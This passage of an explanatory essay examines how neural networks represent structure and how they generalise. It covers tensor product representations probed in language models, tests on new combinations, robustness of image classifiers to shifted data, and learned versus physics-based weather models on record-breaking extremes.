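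Adding the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but the bound versions differ. We can find the subject of the first sentence by splitting its sum into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplying each pair by the subject vector, number by number, and adding the products within each pair, which gives 2 and 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the subject vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". The same steps with the object vector give 6 and 2, then (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". A network can do this with ordinary weighted sums.

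The recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are uncorrelated. If the object vector were (1, 0), the same calculation would return "cats" plus half of "dogs". A different set of multipliers would still separate the two words, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. When a structure has more roles than the vectors can keep apart, the fillers start to mix, and Smolensky showed that accuracy then declines gradually.

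This resolves the objection about John's two units. "Cats" contributes the same two numbers whether it is the subject or the object, and the subject vector can be bound to any filler, including one that has never been a subject. The drawback is size, since binding a filler of 300 numbers to a role of 50 takes 15,000 products, and placing one structure inside another multiplies the total again.

Smolensky wanted networks to represent structure with such vectors while still processing it through many soft constraints at once. Using the vectors merely to run conventional programs might make those programs faster and more tolerant of faulty hardware, he wrote, but "they will be just as brittle".

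Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with two objections. When a symbolic program stores "cats chase dogs", it also stores "cats", and that symbol can have effects of its own. The vector (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain (1, 2) anywhere, so they argued its supposed parts could not cause anything. They also said Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, not that it had to be.

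### Looking for roles inside trained networks

At the time, Smolensky doubted that existing learning methods could produce representations of language without a designer's help. Language models later learned their own. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), he and three colleagues tested whether the vectors inside ordinary networks are close to tensor products, even though nobody designed them that way.

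Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles. For a list of letters, the role might be a letter's position from the left, its position from the right, or both. The researchers then train a formula to imitate the network's vectors. Training adjusts only the filler vectors, the role vectors and a single linear transformation, the same for every input, that is applied to the sum. They then replace the network's vector with the formula's and let the rest of the network finish the task. If the answers stay right, the formula has captured everything in the vector needed for the task.

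Such a formula can fit only some networks. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. Most conceivable networks would not meet this condition.

McCoy and colleagues first trained four kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the formula used positions counted from both ends as roles, the networks working from its vectors gave entirely correct answers more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% of the time in the other. A formula that ignored order did badly, except with networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Roles made from each letter's two neighbours, like the triples in the past-tense model, also did worse than positions, even though there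 were 729 of them and only 21 position roles, so the good results do not come just from having more numbers to adjust.

They then studied seven language models, including GPT-2-XL and newer models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. In these models, the vector for the full stop that ends a sentence contains much of the sentence. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the words from that vector, was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was just as accurate when given the formula's vector instead. For more complicated sentences, the words' positions predicted the vectors better than their grammatical roles did, so the full stop's vector seems mainly to encode word order.

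That experiment shows what the vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with vectors computed from a formula, keeping the originals only for wording that was the same in every example. The best formula used roles suited to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x", and let each word's vector carry information about the words before it. With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

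Because the whole is a sum, the researchers could also change one part of it. In the small example above, suppose birds = (0, 2). Subtracting dogs ⊗ object from (4, −2, 3, 1) and adding birds ⊗ object gives (1, 1, 4, 0), which stands for "cats chase birds". All four numbers have changed, but the subject is still "cats". When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 in this way, turning the 3 into an 8, the model usually answered −34 instead of −14.

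The researchers could also move a word to another role. The model was given "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and had to put it into the present tense. The researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, and the model then responded as if the sentence had described polite economists. Edits like this worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

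Changing a word usually required editing only that word's vector. Moving it to another role worked much less well without also editing other words' vectors, so the model's information about structure is spread across more vectors than its information about which words are present.

The edits are a good reply to Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. A part that no unit holds separately can still have effects, since replacing it with another changes the answer as one would predict.

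The formula might still have learned "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items, the arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised, and that would undermine the result. To check this, McCoy and colleagues kept some pairings, such as the letter C in third place, out of the formula's training and then tested it on them. If the network's vectors had no systematic structure, the formula could place the leftover letters only by chance, and with three letters it would be right one time in six. It did better than that for every network and task except GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and one small network that interleaved letters.

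McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tasks are fully systematic, meaning that a short conventional program could do them perfectly. Most uses of language are not this systematic. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves, and the method describes the finished vectors without explaining how a network computes them.

### Behaviour on new combinations

The check with the letter C withheld pairings from the formula, but the networks had been trained on those pairings. Testing Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection, that a network need not be systematic, requires withholding combinations from the network during training.

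Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can handle new combinations in 2018, using a small artificial language called SCAN. A network had to turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP, JUMP, LEFT TURN, WALK. After training on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands, it got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network was right on only about 1% of new commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". Networks also had trouble with length. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, they got at best about 21% right on commands that needed 24 or more.

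The random test is a weaker test of new commands than it seems, because almost every part of each command had appeared in very similar surroundings during training. In the "jump" test, training did not push the network to represent "jump" like "walk", because treating it as a fixed phrase with a fixed answer worked perfectly well. For much the same reason, facts learned with one code for "bicycle" in the duplicated English did not transfer to the other.

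McCoy and colleagues suggest that this explains how a network can have systematic representations and still fail on new combinations. It may build them only for the combinations in its training data. They compare this to word2vec's analogies. If "queen" had never occurred in the text, training could not have put its vector in the right place relative to "king", "man" and "woman". They also cite an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

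In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a network can learn to combine known words in new ways if it gets the right practice. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The words changed meaning from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. In each task the network saw a few examples, such as "dax" paired with a red circle and another word used to repeat things three times, and then had to interpret a new combination. The trained network did about as well as people on new instructions, getting roughly 80% right, and made similar mistakes. The same approach brought errors below 1% on the SCAN commands with "jump". It still failed when commands called for longer sequences of actions than the network had practised.

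So the network had learned to be systematic in the kind of combination it had practised. This supports Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that nothing about networks guarantees systematicity, but it is also evidence that networks can acquire it. Griffiths and colleagues think language models get similar practice in pretraining, because texts often introduce a name or term and then use it again, so the model has to infer the meaning from a few earlier uses.

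Language models do produce new combinations. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training text, and newer models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. It is harder to judge how systematic the models are, because a training text of trillions of words already contains most of the combinations a tester is likely to think of.

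Researchers alter familiar problems to test whether models can handle new ones. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 hard competition problems in mathematics so that they looked much the same but the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored about 16 and 13 percentage points lower than on the original problems. Some of the drop occurred because the new problems were harder, but the models also sometimes applied the old method where it no longer worked.

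An earlier test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every message, so a program that applied it would be equally accurate on all of them. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when they were likely English sentences, but only 47% when they were very unlikely ones.

Results on longer problems are more disputed. In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023. Accuracy was high for small stacks but fell to zero for large ones, even when the prompt explained how to solve the puzzle. Critics replied that some of the longest answers hit the limit on how much a model could write,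 and that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle in the study had no solution.

Small slips could also produce such a collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete 31 moves without an error 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. People also fail on long sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the cause is limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar, because pencil and paper help. But slips cannot explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on a river crossing that needed only 11. The tower is a much more common puzzle, so familiarity probably mattered more than length.

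These models are all old now, and their successors have found long proofs that pass Lean's checks. They couldn't do this if they failed whenever familiar steps came in a new order. But a model may fail many times before it finds a proof, so we can't tell from a successful proof how reliably the model combines steps on a single try.

### Do networks succeed by becoming symbolic?

Griffiths and colleagues draw on a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr when they say that symbols describe the problem and networks describe the process of solving it. The rule "add -ed" describes what an English speaker has to produce with a new verb, while the network's weights describe how the speaker produces it. Griffiths and colleagues add that people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are more likely to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable.

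McCoy and colleagues think the process involves symbols as well. In their view, which is close to Smolensky's in 1988, networks do well on symbolic tasks because training has led them to build approximate symbolic structures. The two views overlap, and McCoy is an author of both papers. A network could also hold symbolic structures but process them unlike any symbolic program, and DISCOVER examines only the structures.

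One result seems to favour the stronger view. McCoy and colleagues tried to reconstruct complicated sentences from the vector at the full stop in a middle layer of GPT-OSS. They succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's imitations. They conclude that the model's vectors are a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure, and that the formula removes the noise. But the test only required the right words in the right order, so the formula may instead have removed other information, such as how plausible the sentence was or what was likely to come next.

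To find out, researchers could test the model with the cleaned vectors on tasks that are only partly systematic, such as deciding whether "the chicken is ready to eat" describes a hungry bird or a meal. If the model did as well or better with them, the leftover part would be noise, and the claim that networks succeed by becoming symbolic would extend beyond arithmetic and word order. If it did worse, the symbolic structure would be only part of what the model was using, and Griffiths and colleagues would have the better description.

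Researchers could test new combinations more directly by training a network on text in which "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. After the network failed on "the dog chased the hedgehog", they would insert the vector that the formula predicts for "hedgehog" as an object. If the network then answered correctly, it would already be able to use the new combination and would lack only the ability to build the right vector for it. If it still failed, its apparent roles would be summaries of the pairings in its training text, and more examples of other words would not necessarily teach it to use roles generally.

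## Do networks cope with noisy and changed inputs?

Inputs can differ from the training data in ways other than new combinations. A photograph may be blurred, a question may contain a typing error, or a camera may point at a place that does not appear in the training photographs. Low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low error on such inputs, because training favours any pattern that predicts the answer in the examples, even if it predicts nothing elsewhere.

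### A cow on the sand

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and half of its training photographs show cows and half show camels. 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The network can also use the animal's shape, but some animals are distant or half hidden, so shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time. Assume the errors from background and shape are independent.

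A network that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training photographs. Using the animal's shape as well cannot improve on this, because the background is more often right when the two clues disagree. The background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of photographs (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse is true in only 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

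Suppose the network is now used on photographs from zoos, where the background matches the animal only half the time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while a network that used only shape would still be right 90% of the time. The network always failed when the background was misleading, but such photographs made up only 5% of the training data and make up 50% of the zoo pictures. Testing it on more photographs from the original source would not have exposed the problem, because it would have scored 95% on those too.

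Better features would help. If the network could also recognise the animal's head, with the same 90% accuracy and independent errors, it would do best to follow the majority of the three clues, which would make it right on 98% of the training photographs and 90% of the zoo pictures. More varied training photographs would also help. If the background matched the animal in only 60% of them, the network would do best to rely on shape, and it would score 90% both in training and at the zoo. Its measured accuracy in training would fall from 95% to 90%, but it would be far more useful at the zoo.

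Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) deliberately set up shortcuts like this in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. In one example, every square in the training images is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, but in the test images colour is unrelated to shape. They trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods, and also combined shortcuts with other changes, such as colours missing from the training images. Combined changes usually did more harm than a single one. Simple random alterations to the training images worked best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods, including some designed specifically to remove shortcuts. This is probably because recolouring or distorting the images makes many accidental clues unreliable at once, without anyone having to know in advance which ones the network would use.

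### Fog, blur and a second set of photographs

By the late 2010s, image networks were very accurate on the standard ImageNet test, and researchers began to test how accurate they were on other images. Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. They then used the altered photographs to test networks trained only on clean images.

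ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassified 23.9% of the clean photographs when allowed one guess for each. It misclassified about 61% of the altered photographs, averaged over all the alterations and severities. Brightness changes did the least harm, with an error rate of about 32%. Impulse noise, which speckles the picture with wrongly coloured dots, did the most, with an error rate of about 77%.

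AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had an error rate of 43.5% on clean photographs and about 79% on altered ones. The newer network had a lower error rate on both, but its rate rose by 37 percentage points when the photographs were altered, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Better design had made networks more accurate but had not reduced the accuracy they lost on altered photographs.

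Even tiny changes to a picture could alter a network's answer. When Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually rescaled a picture, a smaller network, ResNet-18, switched its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

Removing noise from images before classification raised the overall error, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Earlier researchers had found that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds. Training on photographs repainted in various artistic styles worked better. It makes surface texture an unreliable clue, and it reduced ResNet-50's corruption error from 77% to 69% of AlexNet's.

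Networks can lose accuracy on new pictures even without added fog or noise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs and tried to repeat the original procedure exactly. They took the pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years, and paid workers checked them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

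Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the networks hardly changed on the new pictures, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This was evidence against the suspicion that a decade of competition had tuned the networks to the particular pictures in the old test, in which case the newest networks should have shown the least real improvement on the new pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures. But later experiments found that people's accuracy on the two sets was similar.

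### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Because accurate networks tend to do better everywhere, a high score on changed pictures may show only that a network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of a network f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed pictures, and β is the accuracy on the changed pictures that one would expect from acc₁. To find β, researchers fit a line to the scores of many standard networks. For the new ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues found that

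β = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2

with all accuracies in per cent. ResNet-101, another standard network, scores 76.2% on the ordinary test, so its expected score on the new one is 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%. It actually scores 64.3%, which gives it an effective robustness of −0.1 points. It loses a lot of accuracy on the new pictures, but no more than other networks of its quality.

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods for making networks robust gave no benefit on natural changes, such as new photographs or objects in unusual settings. Success against artificial blur and noise at best weakly predicted success on natural changes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural changes. It added only about one to two points in the best cases, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

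A network can also have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Taori and colleagues tested whether networks gave steady answers across neighbouring frames of a video. On one such test, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Their accuracy fell less on the changed pictures, but it was lower to begin with. A useful method has to raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the changed pictures.

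### CLIP

The first large gain came in 2021, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP. They trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and training adjusts both so that a picture's vector is closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

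The best CLIP model matched ResNet-101 on the ordinary test and beat it on every changed version:

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The new photographs of Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that had fooled ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 77.1% |

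On the new photographs, CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points, well above any previous result on that test. The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because the builders of the test in that row chose pictures that a close relative of ResNet-101 had got wrong.

CLIP was trained on far more pictures than earlier networks, with captions instead of category labels and a different training objective, so its scores alone could not show which change had made it more robust. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. If captions were the cause, models trained on ImageNet's pictures with their original captions should have been unusually robust, but they were not. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with those from YFCC, a broader collection from Flickr, did change robustness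 substantially. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training pictures explained most of CLIP's robustness, while the number of pictures, the captions and the training objective explained little or none of it. Captions were still useful because they made it easy to gather a varied collection without paying people to label it.

### Better features or fewer surprises?

Varied data could help in two ways, either of which would have prevented the cow network's mistakes. It might teach a network features that work everywhere, such as the shape of the animal, or it might simply include cows on sand, so that the test is familiar. CLIP's training pictures came from all over the internet, which contains many sketches and cartoons. ResNet-101 had trained almost entirely on photographs, so a sketch was a much bigger change for it than for CLIP.

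If networks learn general features from varied data, larger data sets should make them robust even to conditions that no training picture shows. If varied data only fill in gaps, larger data sets should help only with the conditions they cover, and events without precedent, such as record-breaking weather, should remain a problem.

In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP models do well mainly because their training data contains close matches to the test pictures. They took a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, deleted those that resembled the test pictures more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, and trained CLIP models on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's success.

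That procedure could remove a sketch very similar to one in the test while leaving many other sketches in place. In 2024 the same group sorted pictures by style into two training sets, one with only natural photographs and the other with only renditions such as drawings and paintings. This time models lost a significant part of their performance on styles they had not trained on. The group concluded that training on data from the whole web gives an "illusion" of generalising to new kinds of picture.

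The two experiments are fairly consistent. CLIP needs to have seen sketches, but not a sketch of the same animal in the same pose, so it does more than match stored pictures. On this evidence, training on varied data produces features that transfer within a broad kind of image, but less well to a kind missing from the training data.

### How much data, and what else

Since then, researchers have compared many trained models to see what makes them robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test pictures with colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, corruptions and artistic styles. They did not tailor these changes to any particular network, though a real attacker might. They measured the failure rate, the share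 of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the alteration.

On average, models with ten times as much training data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and models with ten times as many weights had one 13.4 points lower. But large models usually have large training sets too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, they obtained:

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights)

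For models of equal size, ten times the data lowered the failure rate by less than half a percentage point. The most robust model was the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, which has 1.14 billion weights and was trained on only 142 million images. Its failure rate was 10.3%, compared with the formula's prediction of about 20%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to DINOv2's rate but did not beat it.

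Zimmerli and colleagues credit DINOv2's success to carefully selected data. That is plausible, but Meta's researchers selected many of the images from the web because they resembled pictures in existing collections, including ImageNet. The selection may have given the model better examples in general, or it may have made the ImageNet test more familiar. The 36 models also differ in many ways at once, so the formula describes a pattern among them and doesn't predict the effect of giving one of them more data.

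The training objective seems to matter somewhat. In the same comparison, the average failure rate was 34.3% for models that learned from human labels, 28.4% for self-supervised models, which learn from the pictures alone (for example, by filling in hidden parts), and 27.9% for models trained like CLIP. The paper's abstract lists the objective among the decisive factors, but its conclusion describes the effect as limited. These averages don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the groups also differ in size and data.

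Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found clearer support for self-supervised training, which gave more robustness than training with labels on a larger data set. They used an image generator to add 14 changes of weather or style gradually, such as snow that thickens until it hides the object. They tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded how severe a change had to be before each one failed. Rankings depended on the kind and severity of the change, so an average score would hide the fact that the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow.

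Dünkel and colleagues also found that state-space models were more robust than transformers or convolutional networks. A state-space model reads the parts of a picture in sequence and updates a running summary, whereas a transformer compares every part with every other. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in models trained like CLIP, each on the same 12 million captioned pictures. Their state-space model averaged 35.2% on five changed versions of ImageNet, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer. The gap between the best and weakest transformers was larger, with the weakest averaging 27.2%.

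The comparison was imperfect because the two kinds of model also used different language models to read the captions, and every image network had already trained on ImageNet. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that design can outweigh the amount of data, and on one of the five tests their model beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many pictures. But on Recht and colleagues' new photographs, both of Shabtay and colleagues' models scored far below OpenAI's best CLIP, one of them reaching 37.0% against CLIP's 70.1%. OpenAI's model was larger and trained on more data, so design alone is not enough.

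Zimmerli and colleagues laid coloured geometric masks over pictures from ten easy categories and showed them to six people, who got more than 93% right even with the strongest mask. At that strength, the best models got about 87% right. After extra training on such masks, ResNet-50 did nearly as well as people. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes and sizes, but not to masks in new colours. As with blur in the earlier experiments, the network had learned to cope with only certain alterations.

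### Typing errors and rewording

Language networks had similar trouble with noise. In 2017 Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk tested translation systems on text with typos and scrambled letters. The systems, which had been trained on clean text, failed on sentences that people could read easily. Training on noisy text helped, but mainly against the kinds of noise it included.

Large language models learn from web pages full of mistakes, and they are much better at reading garbled text. In 2023 Qi Cao and colleagues scrambled all the letters within each word, and GPT-4 reconstructed the original sentences almost perfectly. Few web pages contain text this badly scrambled, so the model could not have relied on matching passages it had seen. It probably combined the letters with the expected meaning of the sentence, as McClelland and colleagues' model of reading did on a tiny scale.

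Changes that people would hardly notice caused more trouble. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the layout of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Some models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This looks like a learned shortcut, because almost every number in an ordinary school problem is needed to solve it.

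Those models are now old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 recent ones on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

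The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. By this stricter measure, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of them solved something in every family at least once, so they mostly had the ability but did not always apply it. Some of the other models were far less consistent, and the lowest reported score was 18.6%.

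A stricter measure always gives a lower score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The fall to 86% therefore doesn't prove that rewording confuses the models, because it also includes variation in their answers to the same question. Such variation is normal, since language models usually choose each token partly at random. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in trials.

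Still, 86% matters more to someone who wants to leave a model working unattended. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, reasoning from the wrong number will not correct it.

### What a rule-based program does instead

If someone types "robbin" into the four-line program about flight, the first three lines do not apply, because the program has a fact about robins but none about robbins. Line 4, "Nothing else flies", then gives the wrong answer without warning. For "pengiun", the same line gives the right answer by luck. It would be safer to report an "unrecognized response", as MYCIN did.

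A programmer can add a spelling corrector that looks for the closest word on the list, which would turn "robbin" into "robin" by removing one letter. But "vat" is one letter away from both "bat" and "cat", so the corrector can't determine which is right. A language model can use the rest of the sentence, so it will almost certainly choose "bat" in "the vat was hanging upside down in a cave". To match this, the programmer would have to write down which words tend to occur with "bat", and then do the same for every other word on the list.

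MYCIN and neural networks also handle missing information differently. If the doctor could not supply a fact, MYCIN could reach the conclusion only if someone had written other rules that led to it without that fact. A network can often fill in the missing information without such rules, but it may confabulate.

A rule-based program is much more consistent. Given the same facts, it normally returns the same answer, and it answers two differently worded questions the same way if it translates them into the same symbols. It may not work at all on wordings its programmers didn't allow for. It would score close to zero on Humanity's First Exam unless someone wrote rules for tasks such as finding steam in a photograph.

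The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. When a program rejects a misspelt name, the user has to type it again. A language model usually saves the user that trouble by guessing the intended word. But if it takes an unfamiliar word for a mistake, it may answer a different question from the one the user asked, and the user may not notice.

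## Learned and hand-written weather models on record-breaking events

CLIP's training data included sketches before it was tested on them, but a heatwave hotter than any on record has no precedent in past data, at least in the place where it happens. Weather forecasting is an unusually direct test of how learned knowledge copes with such events, because two kinds of model forecast the same days. One uses equations that physicists wrote, and the other has learned from decades of past weather.

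### How each model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this step until it reaches the forecast day. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so people also write approximate rules for their effects. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses boxes about 9 km wide in 137 layers.

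GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, contains none of these equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now. It then uses that output as a new input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its designers built in a mesh of points covering the globe, and the network applies the same weights across the mesh, much as a convolutional network does across a picture. It learned the rest from weather data since 1979.

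Learned weather models still depend partly on hand-written physics models. They train mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which ECMWF fills the gaps between measurements with an older version of its physics model. They also usually start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state made partly with a physics model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling".

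Learned models forecast everyday conditions better than hand-written ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. That advantage does not necessarily carry over to record-breaking events. The equations in a hand-written model such as HRES hold at 45 °C just as they do at 35 °C, even if 45 °C is a new record. A network has only been fitted to past values, and its training does not determine what it will do beyond them. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, the statistician Zhongwei Zhang says learned models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". One counterargument is that a network trained on the whole globe has such temperatures somewhere in its training data, and may have learned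 how heat builds up.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Hand-written models forecast record-breaking events better than learned models in the first global test. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into about 244,000 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single hot spell could set heat records in many cells.

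The study compared HRES with GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest for forecasts only a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

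Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, or forecasting beyond the range of their training data. They kept that conclusion in the revised version of their paper, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They expected models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same past weather.

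But many of these records fell within the range of the models' training data. A heat record for January may be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place, and a record for London may be a normal summer temperature in Madrid. A network might forecast such an event by applying what it learned about another season or region.

### Dubai's rain

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, as Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how well learned models forecast the storm. In the ERA5 data used for the study, rainfall over an area about 100 km across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data.

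GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi's five-day forecast got the time and place right but stayed below 33 mm. GraphCast therefore forecast an amount well above the local record, which is evidence against a fixed upper limit on forecasts at that location.

Sun and colleagues considered two explanations for GraphCast's Dubai forecast. A model could extrapolate from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could learn from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere between 20° and 50° north, some with more rain. GraphCast's forecast was also sensitive to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, so it could use distant information. The researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast did badly on the strongest storms of this type in the Northern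 Hemisphere, which brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours.

Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have tested this directly, but it would have required too much computation. Some of the same researchers had run such an experiment on FourCastNet, another learned model. After they removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its training data, it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed these cyclones from only one ocean basin, it had some success forecasting category 5 storms there.

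### Forecasting the average

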